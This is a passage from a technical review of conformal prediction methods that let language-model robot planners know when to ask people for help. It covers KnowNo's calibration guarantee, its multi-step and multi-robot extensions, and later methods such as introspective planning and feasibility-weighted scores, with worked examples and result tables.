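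KnowNo therefore uses a stricter guarantee. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the coverage of the resulting threshold is at least 1 − ε. To achieve this, the program calibrates at a smaller error level, ε̂, chosen so that

Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v) ≥ 1 − ε, where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

The left-hand side is the coverage that a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets exceed. The brackets around (N + 1)ε̂ mean rounding down. Ren and colleagues use N = 400 and δ = 0.01. For a target of 0.85, the largest v that satisfies the condition is 44, so ε̂ is 44/401, or about 0.110. The program then takes the 357th smallest nonconformity score as q. Without the correction, it would take the 341st, and nearly half of all calibration sets would give coverage below 85%. The worst 1% of them would give coverage below about 81%.

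The correction makes the robot ask some extra questions, because it raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89%, when the user asked for only 85%. The margin is wider with fewer labelled examples. With 100, ε̂ would have to be about 0.07 and average coverage would be 93%. With fewer than 29, no threshold would satisfy the condition, and the robot would have to ask about everything.

Higher targets require more calibration examples. At δ = 0.01, a target of 99% requires at least 459, so 400 are not quite enough. This matters for the robots that most need a guarantee, such as those in hospitals.

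Even the stricter guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all tasks. A robot with a target of 85% could do better than that on clear instructions and worse on ambiguous ones.

### From coverage to completed tasks

Coverage describes the prediction set, but the user cares about whether the robot does the right thing. Ren and colleagues connect the two by going through what can happen:

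- The set contains only the correct action, and the robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct action among others. The robot asks, and the person chooses the correct one.
- The set does not contain the correct action. The robot either carries out a single wrong action or asks, in which case the person finds no correct option and stops it.

If people answer correctly and the low-level policy can carry out the action, the task fails only when the correct action is missing from the set. The probability of that is at most ε, so the robot succeeds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks. This also holds when none of the planner's four suggestions is right, because "an option not listed here" then counts as the correct option, and a person who selects it tells the robot what to do.

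The limit of ε applies to all tasks together, including those where a person helped, so it constrains failures in the tasks the robot does alone much less tightly. Suppose a robot with a success target of 85% asks for help in 67 of every 100 tasks and acts alone in the other 33. All 15 permitted failures could occur in those 33 tasks, an overstep rate of 45%, and the guarantee would still hold. The real rate is probably lower, because in some of the failures a person stops the robot. Still, an 85% target doesn't guarantee 85% success when the robot doesn't ask. Sadinle and colleagues mention earlier work by Denis and Hebiri that controls the error rate among single-answer outputs, but only for problems with two possible answers.

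### When several actions are acceptable

Sometimes more than one action is right. A person who asks for a cola may be equally happy with a Coke or a Pepsi. Requiring the prediction set to contain both would lower the threshold, and the robot would ask more questions without being more useful.

KnowNo requires only that the set contain the acceptable action with the highest score. During calibration, the labeller marks every acceptable option, and the program computes the nonconformity score from the highest-scoring one. If the Coke scores 0.5 and the Pepsi 0.3, the scenario's nonconformity score is 0.5. The other steps stay the same, and the proof still holds because applying the same rule to every scenario preserves exchangeability. The set contains the highest-scoring acceptable action whenever it contains any acceptable action, because if the Pepsi passes the threshold, so does the Coke.

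Ren and colleagues give an example with a bottled tea, a RedBull and a Pepsi on the counter. The person says "Bring me something to drink", and any of the three will do. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking. Simple Set, the simpler method that adds up scores, kept both the tea and "an option not listed here", so the robot would have asked.

The rule still allows some pointless questions. With a threshold of 0.21, the Coke at 0.5 and the Pepsi at 0.3 would both pass, and the robot would ask which one to bring even though the person doesn't mind. The robot can't tell from the scores that both are acceptable.

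The labeller also decides which actions are acceptable. In the kitchen tests, either drink counts as correct for "Bring me a cola", but for "Put the Coke in the drawer" only the drawer the person had in mind but didn't name is correct. Plenty of people would care more about the drink than the drawer. Since the guarantee defines success by the labels, a lenient labeller could produce a robot that asks a fussy user too rarely.

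### Smaller sets and fewer questions

Ren and colleagues' claim that KnowNo keeps help to a minimum rests on a theorem by Sadinle and colleagues. Suppose one knew the true probability that each option is correct in each scene. Of all the rules that reach a given coverage, the one with the smallest average set keeps every option whose true probability is above a single fixed threshold. (The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the correct options do not pile up exactly at the threshold.)

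Adding any option to a scene's set makes the set one larger, but it raises coverage by the probability that the option is correct. Adding the most probable options first, across all scenes, and stopping once coverage reaches the target therefore keeps the sets as small as possible on average. This is the same as applying one probability threshold in every scene.

For example, take two scenes that occur equally often and a coverage target of 95%. The two options have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in scene A, and 0.6 and 0.4 in scene B. A threshold of 0.3 keeps one option in A and both in B, so coverage is 0.9 in A and 1 in B, which averages 0.95. The robot asks only in B. Simple Set, with its level at 0.95, keeps both options in both scenes, so the robot asks every time. Even with perfect probabilities, Simple Set leads to twice as many questions here because it applies the 95% target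 to each scene instead of to the average.

However, a planner's scores are not true probabilities. Ren and colleagues suggest that the scores may be a good approximation for language models trained on large amounts of data. That looks optimistic given how far GPT-4.1's confidence was from its accuracy in the puzzle study. Distorted scores would do no harm if they kept the options in the same order, but a bias towards certain letters or towards the top drawer changes the order. The coverage guarantee still holds in that case, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

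Even with perfect scores, smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions. Suppose one rule produces sets of 1, 1 and 4 options in three scenes, and another produces sets of 2, 2 and 2. Both average 2 options, but the robot asks in one scene under the first rule and in all three under the second.

Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86 when they switched to a version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions, mainly because there were fewer sets of three or four. The help rate stayed at 67%, so people would have been asked for help just as often, but with fewer options to choose from on average.

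*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) aims to reduce the number of sets with more than one option. It derives a new nonconformity score from a loss that adds 1 whenever a set has more than one option and λ for each option in the set. When λ is very large, only the set's size matters and the method becomes KnowNo's rule. When λ is zero, the set contains either the top option alone or the whole list, so a robot would act if the top score were high enough and otherwise ask without narrowing down the choice. The coverage guarantee holds for every λ because it holds for any nonconformity score.

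They tested the method on a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, using the probabilities that an eight-billion-parameter language model assigned to the letters A to D. The target coverage was 95%, and the results are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Coverage | Average set size | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all scores (as in KnowNo) | 95.0% | 2.43 | 67.5% |
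| Both charges combined | 95.0% | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Top option or whole list (λ = 0) | 95.0% | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Adding up scores (as in Simple Set) | 96.5% | 2.65 | 74.5% |

If each of these sets had led to a question, the combined rule would have cut the help rate by almost nine percentage points compared with KnowNo's rule, with only slightly longer lists. Setting λ to zero would have saved a few more questions, but each one would have made a person read all four options. That is worth it if people mind being interrupted more than they mind reading a long list.

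The result probably applies to robots to some extent, because KnowNo's scores are also letter probabilities. Wang and colleagues found a larger reduction, from 78.8% to 63.8%, for microscope images with eight categories. But they did not test a robot, and their method needs additional labelled data for choosing λ. They set aside 4,000 of the exam questions for this, ten times the size of KnowNo's whole calibration set, though a robot builder could perhaps manage with fewer examples.

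### KnowNo's results on single-step tasks

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on the simulated arm that moves coloured blocks and bowls. They tested attribute, spatial and numeric ambiguity separately, using 400 random calibration scenarios for each and running 200 trials of each method per type of ambiguity, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, counting answers over 20 runs, the two prompting methods (listing the possible letters, and labelling an action "Certain" or "Uncertain"), and never asking.

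KnowNo's success rates were the closest to the target overall. The other methods' rates moved further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. With 200 trials, chance can move a measured rate of 85% by about five points in either direction, so only the larger deviations are informative. The method's main assumption, exchangeability, held by construction because the test and calibration scenarios came from the same random generator. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when this assumption is true, as the proof implies.

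It is more informative to compare how much help each method needs for the same success rate. Ren and colleagues plotted success against help, varying KnowNo's target from 75% to 99% and Simple Set's level from 40% to 99%. KnowNo generally needed less help for a given success rate. The gap was widest in the more ambiguous settings, where it was as much as 24% at some success levels, but elsewhere in the paper they report a typical saving of 10–15% over other methods.

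The researchers tested the methods on a physical robot in an office kitchen. Each task had a single step, with three objects on the counter from a list of 18 that included drinks, snacks, sponges and bowls. To compare the methods at equal success, they searched in simulation for the Simple Set level that matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Method | Level set | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help rate |
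|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Never asking | none | 62% | 51% | n/a | 0% |

The comparison was fairly generous to Simple Set, because finding the right level for it also requires tasks with known answers. A user without such tasks would presumably have set the level to 85% and been asked even more questions.

An unreliable low-level policy can keep the robot from completing the target share of tasks even when the planner meets its target. The policy carried out about 86% of actions successfully, and 86% of the planner's 87% success rate is about 75%, close to the 76% of tasks that the robot completed. A user who set the target to 85% would therefore have got a completion rate nine points below it.

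The mix of instructions also suggests that KnowNo asked more often than the tasks required. Ren and colleagues drew the instructions in equal shares from seven types. Two types are clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", and two allow any of several objects, such as "Bring me a cola". These four types, 57% of the instructions, did not call for a question. The other three leave out a location, involve a hazard or depend on what a pronoun refers to. If the trials followed this mix, at most 43% of them could have justified a question, but the robot asked in 67%. At least 24% of trials, more than a third of those in which it asked, would then have included an unnecessary question. The threshold worked as designed, and the robot most likely asked too often because the planner's scores did not separate clear instructions from unclear ones well enough.

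In the test with the two-armed robot, where every instruction was ambiguous, KnowNo planned correctly in 84% of cases, against a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues then ran ten trials on the physical robot, which succeeded in nine and asked for help in nine. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

### The cost of the labels

Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples (13.5 seconds each) and about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples (36 seconds each). This is much less work than training a model, which is one of the method's main attractions.

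Replacing the planner may mean labelling the examples again, though. Each label marks the correct option in a list generated by a particular language model, and a different model will generate a different list. Someone has to check the examples again or write a program that recognises the correct option from a description of the goal. Either way, the threshold needs recomputing because the new model's scores will differ.

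Labelling is also easier in a laboratory, where the researchers generate the scenarios and know the intended goal of each. Ren and colleagues imagine a future robot collecting its calibration set in the user's home, with the user explaining what they meant. Few households would want to do this for 400 examples before the guarantee takes effect. A builder could use only 100, but the safety margin would be wider and the robot would ask for help more often from then on.

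## Extending the guarantee to plans of several steps

Most household jobs require more than one decision. A robot that sorts three pieces of food onto two plates has to choose three actions, each after seeing the result of the last. The guarantee for a single decision does not carry over to a plan like this.

Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. If each prediction set contains the correct action 85% of the time, and misses at different steps are independent, then all five sets in a five-step plan contain the correct action only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of the time.

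The other reason is that the steps are not exchangeable with the calibration scenarios, so one can't treat them as new draws from the same source. Once the robot puts an egg on the blue plate, the egg is there in later scenes, so the scenes within a task depend on each other. Ren and colleagues point out that the robot's actions also change which scenes it will see later.

### Splitting the error budget

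The simplest fix is to divide the tolerated failure rate among the steps. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are dependent (the union bound). A user who accepts a 15% failure rate over five steps can therefore allow 3% at each step, which requires 97% coverage. The program would calibrate each step on steps at the same position in other tasks, because these are exchangeable even though the steps within a task are not.

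The robot then asks for help more often, because higher coverage needs a lower threshold. In the earlier example with 19 scenes, raising coverage from 80% to 95% made the robot offer all five options instead of two. Higher coverage also requires more labelled tasks. Under KnowNo's stricter guarantee, the minimum is 29 for 85% coverage and 152 for 97%. A 20-step plan would need 99.25% coverage per step and at least 612 labelled tasks.

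Ren and colleagues consider earlier robotics work that relied on the union bound too conservative. The bound allows for the worst case, in which no two errors fall in the same task. Suppose a user accepts 15 failures in 100 five-step tasks, and 15 of the tasks are so confusing that the planner gives the correct action a low score at every step. To reach 97% at each step, the threshold has to drop far enough to include the correct action in 12 of those 15 tasks, and the robot will then ask needless questions in the other 85 too. The robot could have kept a high threshold, failed all 15 confusing tasks, and still met the user's target.

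### Treating a whole task as one example

KnowNo avoids this waste by calibrating on whole tasks:

1. Collect N tasks and work through each one, taking the correct action at every step. Record the score that the planner gives to each correct action.
2. Give each task the lowest of these scores. If the correct actions score 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7, the task's score is 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 0.65.
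3. Compute the threshold from the N nonconformity scores, exactly as for single decisions.
4. In a new task, apply this one threshold at every step.

Suppose nine calibration tasks have lowest scores of 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.12. For a target of 80%, the program takes the eighth of the nine nonconformity scores in ascending order, which is 0.72, so the threshold is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the correct actions in a new task scored 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7, they would all pass.

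Whole tasks are exchangeable even though their steps are not, so the proof for single decisions applies with "task" in place of "scenario". Compared with splitting the error budget across steps, the method saves questions mainly when the planner's difficulties are concentrated in certain tasks. If misses at five steps were independent, an overall rate of 85% would require 96.8% per step, barely less than the 97% required under a split budget. Longer plans still tend to need more questions, because the lowest of ten scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three, which lowers the threshold.

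### Why one threshold works at every step

The calibration guarantee applies to whole sequences of actions. With five options at each of three steps, there are 125 possible sequences, and the prediction set for the task consists of those whose lowest score across the steps is at least the threshold. The robot can't compute this set in advance because it hasn't seen the later scenes, so it builds a separate set at each step. Ren and colleagues prove that combining these separate sets gives the same set of sequences.

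Write τ for the threshold, y₁, …, y_T for a sequence of actions and f_t(y_t) for the score of the action at step t.

1. The sequence is in the whole-task set if and only if the smallest of f₁(y₁), …, f_T(y_T) is at least τ.
2. The smallest of several numbers is at least τ if and only if every one of them is.
3. f_t(y_t) ≥ τ means that y_t is in the prediction set at step t.

A sequence is therefore in the whole-task set exactly when each of its actions is in the set for its step, so the step-by-step sets contain the whole correct sequence with probability at least 1 − ε. The argument relies on using the minimum score. If the average were used instead, a sequence could pass even though one of its actions fell below the threshold.

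The guarantee still holds when a robot makes a mistake and reaches a scene unlike any in the calibration data, where every scene follows from correct actions. As long as the prediction set has contained the correct action at every step so far, the robot has taken that action, either alone or after asking, so the current scene is also one that correct actions lead to. The first time the correct action is missing, the task counts as failed in the proof, so later mistakes cannot add to the failure count. The probability of such a miss is at most ε.

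If anything, this makes the guarantee slightly pessimistic, because putting a donut on the wrong plate still counts as a failure even if the robot later moves it. But the argument depends on the person answering correctly, since a wrong answer also leads to unfamiliar scenes.

Using one threshold for all tasks can also make long tasks fail more often than short ones. If half of the tasks have one step, half have five, and the robot has an independent 5.5% chance of missing the correct action at each step, it would succeed in 94.5% of the short tasks and about 75% of the long ones. The average is 85%, so the guarantee holds, but a user who mostly gives long tasks would see a success rate closer to 75%.

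### Tasks with several valid orders

Many tasks have more than one correct sequence of actions. A robot can pick up a blue, a yellow and a green block in six different orders. For a single decision, KnowNo uses the acceptable action with the highest score, but in a longer task, the acceptable actions at each step depend on the robot's earlier actions. After the robot picks up the blue block, for example, only the yellow and green blocks remain.

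Ren and colleagues treat the valid sequences as a tree and keep only one branch. At each step, the program picks the highest-scoring action among those that are acceptable given the actions already chosen. The lowest score along this branch becomes the task's score.

When the robot acts alone and correctly, it stays on the branch, because a lone acceptable option must be the highest-scoring one. When it asks, it stays on the branch only if the person chooses the highest-scoring acceptable option, so Ren and colleagues list the options in order of score and ask the person to pick the first one that is right.

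This is an odd requirement, because most people would expect to be free to choose when either the blue or the green block would do. If someone picks the green block for no particular reason, the robot follows a branch that the calibration did not cover. The guarantee then no longer strictly applies, although in a task this simple the choice would probably not affect the outcome.

### The food-sorting robot

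Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food. A simulated person liked 14 of the 28 items, mostly healthy ones, and disliked the other 14. Each trial put three items on the table, with at least one from each group. The robot had to move the liked items to a blue plate and the disliked ones to a green plate, but the prompt revealed the person's opinion of only ten of the 28.

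The target was 75%. As in the kitchen test, the researchers first matched Simple Set to KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation. They then ran 50 trials of each of these two methods on the physical robot.

| Method | Level set | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
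| Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | none | 41% | 38% | n/a | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came very close to its target, and asking for help nearly doubled the share of correct plans. It averaged about 1.7 questions per three-step trial, compared with 2.2 for Simple Set. KnowNo completed four of its 50 trials without asking a question and Simple Set completed none, but this difference could be due to chance.

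A person who has to answer 1.7 questions about three pieces of food, and still finds about one task in four done wrong, might as well sort the food themselves. This is not entirely the method's fault. Given how the researchers drew the items, about 96% of trials would include at least one food that the prompt did not mention, so a robot that asked only about unmentioned foods would have interrupted people about as often as KnowNo did. A good planner could have guessed some of the answers, such as that this person likes lettuce, but would have had no good reason to expect a dislike of mango.

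Still, the result shows how quickly questions add up over a task. If a robot asks for help at each step with probability p, independently of other steps, it interrupts a task of T steps at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 0.58 and three steps, this gives 93%, close to the 92% in the test. Even a robot that asked at 10% of steps would interrupt 65% of ten-step tasks. The help rate per step can therefore greatly understate how often a user's tasks are interrupted.

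### What a higher target buys

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports both the help rate per step and the share of missions that finish without a question. Its planner, a small language model with one billion parameters, chooses among six moves, such as "turn left" and "pick up", in a simulated grid of coloured objects. A typical mission is "put the yellow ball next to the red key".

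CoFineLLM reduces the number of questions by retraining the planner on 4,000 missions. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the correct action a high score. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when both the correct action and a wrong one pass the threshold. The penalty equals the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong action exceeds the threshold. Since training changes the scores, the program recomputes the threshold at regular intervals. After training, CoFineLLM calibrates the model in the usual way, so the guarantee needs no new proof.

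At a target of 95%, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary training cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from teaching the model the task. The table shows the results with the penalty at four targets.

| Target | Missions planned correctly | Steps with a question | Missions without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
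| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target success rate from 85% to 95% increased actual success by less than two percentage points, but the share of missions in which the robot asked a question rose from 8% to 50%. The guarantee sets only a minimum success rate, and the robot was already far above it at the lower target. In a case like this, a user would do better to keep the lower target and measure actual success on a few hundred test missions than to accept frequent interruptions for a higher guarantee.

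The missions name objects by colour, so most of the remaining questions presumably come from the planner's lack of skill rather than from unclear instructions, and a person who answers one, such as whether to turn left, is doing the robot's planning.

### Breaking a mission into sub-tasks

Another way to reduce questions is to give the planner shorter tasks. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, do this with a system called HERACLEs. The user writes each sub-task in ordinary language but connects them with linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. For example, let π₁ stand for "deliver the apple to A" and π₂ for "deliver the Coke to A". The formula

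◇π₁ ∧ ◇π₂ ∧ (¬π₁ U π₂)

means that the robot must eventually (◇) do both, and must not (¬) deliver the apple until (U) it has delivered the Coke.

A conventional program, the symbolic planner, reads the formula and picks the next sub-task. The language model then plans up to seven steps for that sub-task, choosing from 17 possible actions at each step. If more than one action passes the threshold, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner, and asks a person for help only if there is none. For example, if a mission calls for either a drink or an apple and the robot is unsure which drink to bring, it can fetch the apple without asking anyone. If the mission requires the drink, switching sub-tasks only postpones the question.

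The researchers tested HERACLEs on 111 simulated missions with up to six sub-tasks, so the longest plans could have up to 42 steps. With two open models, Llama 2-13b and Llama 3-8b, HERACLEs planned 91% to 93% of missions correctly at a target of 90%, and 97% to 98% at a target of 95%. The table gives the help rates of HERACLEs and KnowNo.

| Model | Target | HERACLEs | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
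| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 24% | 71% |

HERACLEs asked for help about twice as often with Llama 3-8b, even though that model planned more missions correctly without help (90% versus 81%). A more accurate planner's scores don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

A further experiment supports the idea that the shorter tasks explain the difference from KnowNo. Wang and colleagues wrote the same mission, four deliveries in any order, in four ways. With each delivery as its own sub-task, the help rate was 10%. It rose to 35% when they merged two deliveries into one sub-task, 50% when they merged three, and 85% when they merged all four, which left the symbolic planner nothing to divide. These are averages over only ten trials, but the increase is large.

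The comparison with KnowNo favours HERACLEs in one respect, because HERACLEs received a temporal logic formula that spells out the mission's structure, while KnowNo had to infer that structure from a plain-language version. Few people would write instructions for a robot in temporal logic. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) addresses this by translating ordinary instructions into temporal logic, with a conformal guarantee for the translation.

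### Teams of robots

Adding robots increases the number of options as well as the number of steps. If each robot has 28 possible actions, a team of two has 784 joint actions, and a team of 15 has about 5 × 10²¹. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this by having the robots choose one after another. In its system, S-ATLAS, each robot's planner receives the earlier robots' choices and scores only its own 28 actions. Calibration treats the whole mission as one long sequence of these choices and again uses the lowest score. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a person can tell which one needs help.

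In 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots and up to ten sub-tasks, S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 planned 94.6% of them correctly at a target of 90% and 96.6% at a target of 95%. It asked for help with 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, those help rates rose to 25% and 40%. Even a low rate can mean several interruptions for a large team. Ten robots that need ten rounds make 100 decisions, so at a rate of 4.4% they ask about four questions per mission.

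Wang and colleagues also compared S-ATLAS with a central planner that applied KnowNo's method to the joint actions of two robots. At a target of 90% with Llama 3-8b, S-ATLAS asked for help with 8% of decisions and the central planner with 30%. Part of the gap probably comes from the counting, since S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each joint decision by the central planner. Counted per joint decision, S-ATLAS would still have asked at most 16% of the time.

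KnowNo usually takes the shortcut of having the language model propose four options, but this did not solve the central planner's problem. The four options included a valid one at 95% of steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. *CommCP* (2026) also applies conformal prediction to teams, using it for communication between agents that run on language models.

S-ATLAS can also avoid questions by having the robots choose again in a different order when one is unsure, before anyone asks a person. In one mission, a robot could not decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge containing it. When another robot chose first, only the fridge passed that robot's threshold. A single reordering removed the doubt in two of the five missions the researchers tried.

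Reordering sub-tasks looks risky for the guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that coverage still holds because the calibration missions can also come in varied orders. But S-ATLAS keeps an order because every prediction set contained one option, which also happens when the planner is confidently wrong. Each new order is another chance for that error, so the failure rate could rise above ε. HERACLEs may have a similar problem when it switches sub-tasks because of uncertainty, though it met its targets in the tests. The success rates for S-ATLAS can't show whether reordering causes more failures, because the researchers measured them with reordering switched off.

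## Adding reasoning, feasibility and motor skill to the confidence score

Conformal prediction keeps the error rate at the user's target whatever scores the planner produces, but the quality of those scores determines how many questions the robot has to ask. Improving the scores can therefore reduce the number of questions without changing the calibration method.

With a better confidence score, the robot asks for help less often. The right actions score higher in the calibration set, which raises the threshold, and the wrong options score lower, so fewer of them reach it. Researchers have tried to improve scores by having the model reason before it answers, by checking whether each action is possible, and by scoring the robot's own movements instead of descriptions of plans.

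### Reasoning from worked explanations

Liang and colleagues have the language model reason about an instruction before it scores the options, with explanations of similar tasks to imitate. They call this introspective planning. The program prepares a store of explanations in advance:

1. People supply tasks, each with a scene, an instruction and the valid actions.
2. For each task, the language model writes candidate actions. It then receives the valid ones and explains why they are valid.
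3. The program files each explanation under a numerical summary of the instruction's meaning.

When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three explanations whose instructions are closest in meaning to it and adds them to the prompt. The model writes candidate actions, reasons about which are safe and follow the instruction, and then scores them. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from these new scores.

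Besides the over-ask and overstep rates, Liang and colleagues measured what the prediction sets contained:

- The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the set holds all the valid options and nothing else.
- The non-compliant contamination rate is the share of sets with at least one option that departs from the instruction.
- The unsafe contamination rate is the share of sets with at least one potentially unsafe option.
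- The unsafe rate is the share of tasks in which the planner settles on an unsafe action without asking.

The table gives the results on 200 kitchen tasks with added hazards, such as a plastic tray that the robot might put in the oven. The planner was GPT-4 Turbo and the target was 85%. In the last column, the model lists the options it classifies as valid, with no threshold and therefore no guarantee.

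| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exact set rate | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-compliant contamination | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe contamination | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
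| Unsafe rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

With conformal prediction, reasoning nearly eliminated over-asking and made the questions more relevant. It did not lower the unsafe rate, although a 0.5-point difference is only one task out of 200.

The original kitchen tasks, without the added hazards, show more clearly why introspective planning asks fewer questions, because both conformal methods succeeded in exactly 83% of 200 tasks. KnowNo asked in 144 tasks and introspective planning in 121. On the 63 clear tasks, the reported rates work out to 30 questions for KnowNo and 2 for introspective planning, so introspective planning asked slightly more often about the ambiguous ones. KnowNo acted alone in 56 tasks and was wrong in 21, while introspective planning acted alone in 79 and was wrong in 20. The overstep rate thus fell from 37.5% to 25.3% even though the number of wrong actions hardly changed.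 Calibration had set the overall error rate, and the better scores mostly turned needless questions into correct actions.

Only 63 of these 200 tasks counted as clear, which seems too few if the 200 included requests such as "Bring me a cola." Liang and colleagues probably class such a request as ambiguous whenever there are two colas on the counter, even if the person would accept either. By that standard, a robot should ask in the other 68.5% of the tasks, but someone who just wants a cola would find many of those questions unnecessary. The exact set rate has the same bias, since a set with only one of two acceptable colas counts as a failure.

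The explanations helped the weaker GPT-3.5 even more. On the tasks with added hazards, its help rate fell from 94.0% to 71.5% and its over-ask rate from 88.5% to 9.0%, while its success rate stayed at about 85%. The rate of unsafe options in its prediction sets fell from 12% to zero.

Liang and colleagues also wrote tasks in which every instruction involved a hazard. KnowNo's prediction sets included an unsafe option in 64% of these tasks, compared with 6% for introspective planning without conformal prediction. They give no figure for introspective planning with conformal prediction. An unsafe option can still cause harm when the robot asks first, because a robot that offers to microwave a metal bowl relies on the person to notice the danger.

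Without human labels showing the valid answers, the model often wrote misleading explanations to store, and the exact set rate with direct prediction was 81.5% instead of 93.0%. In tests with GPT-3.5, a store of about 200 tasks did nearly as well as larger ones, and labelling that many takes 45 minutes at the speed of Ren and colleagues. The stored tasks have to be separate from the calibration set. Otherwise each calibration task could retrieve its own explanation, the right actions would score unrealistically high, and the threshold would be too strict for new tasks. The longer prompts also roughly double the cost of running the model, from $4.80 to $9.80 in one comparison with KnowNo.

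The model did better on almost every measure when it simply listed the valid options than when it used conformal prediction, which raises the question of whether conformal prediction helps. Part of the gap comes from the 85% target, because the procedure deliberately sets a threshold that some right actions will miss, even if the planner could do better. A target of about 96% would make the comparison fairer, and the conformal version would then ask for help more often. Another part comes from the scores, which add up to 1, so three valid actions have to share the probability. Calibration only ensures that the set contains the action the person had in mind.

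Liang and colleagues tried to fix this by scoring whole sets of options. They asked the model whether each possible set contained exactly the valid options, and then calibrated those answers. With five options, there are 31 non-empty sets. The results were too cautious to be useful, and the gap between direct and conformal prediction remains. Someone whose tasks closely resemble the test tasks might reasonably prefer direct prediction, but they could not set a target or bound the errors.

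Introspective planning also does not separate ambiguity in the instruction from the model's own ignorance, which Liang and colleagues warn could make it unsafe in critical systems. Retrieved explanations could mislead the model, because the right answer depends on details. For example, a metal tray is the safe choice for an oven, but a metal bowl is dangerous in a microwave.

### Discounting impossible and unsafe actions

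A language model sometimes proposes an action with an object that is not there, especially if the person mentioned it. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, lower the scores of such actions. Their system multiplies each option's score p* by a feasibility estimate a between 0 and 1:

p(y) = p*(y) × a(y)

SayCan had used the same kind of product, but its estimates came from functions that its builders had to train for each skill. LAP needs no training. It can compute the estimate in three ways:

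- The context check gives 1 if every object named in the action is on the list of objects in the scene, and 0 otherwise.
- The perception check runs an image-recognition model on the camera picture and averages its confidence that each named object is there.
- The prompt check asks the language model, "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" The estimate is the probability that it gives to "True".

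Suppose there are a mug, a Coke and a sponge on the counter, and a person says "Bring me my coffee cup." The planner might take "coffee cup" to be a further object besides the mug. With a threshold of 0.21 and the context check, the scores could look like this:

| Option | Planner's score | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the mug | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Bring the coffee cup | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
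| Bring the Coke | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Bring the sponge | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

On the planner's scores alone, two options pass, and the robot asks whether the person wants the mug or a cup that doesn't exist. After multiplication only the mug passes, so the robot brings it. (In practice one would recompute the threshold from the products.)

The products no longer add up to 1, which helps the robot recognize when it has no good option. Suppose the person asks for a Coke when there is only a Pepsi, and the planner gives 0.80 to the Coke, 0.10 to the Pepsi and 0.10 to everything else. The Coke's score drops to zero, no option passes the threshold, and the robot asks. If the program rescaled the products to add up to 1, the Pepsi's score would rise to 0.5 and the robot would bring it without asking.

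The context check depends on matching names. If the scene description lists the object as "mug" and the planner outputs "bring the cup", the right action scores zero. When this happens in more calibration tasks than the tolerated failure rate allows, the threshold drops to zero and every option passes. LAP also needs the prompt check to detect danger, because the metal bowl is on the counter and so passes the context check.

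Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on KnowNo's two main sets of tasks. On the simulated tabletop, the context check cut the help rate from KnowNo's 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. In the kitchen tasks on a physical robot, the context and prompt checks together cut the help rate from 63% to 42% at a success rate of 70%. The gain across all thresholds was more modest. The area under the success-versus-help curve, where larger is better, rose from 0.699 to 0.780 on the tabletop and from 0.67 to 0.72 in the kitchen.

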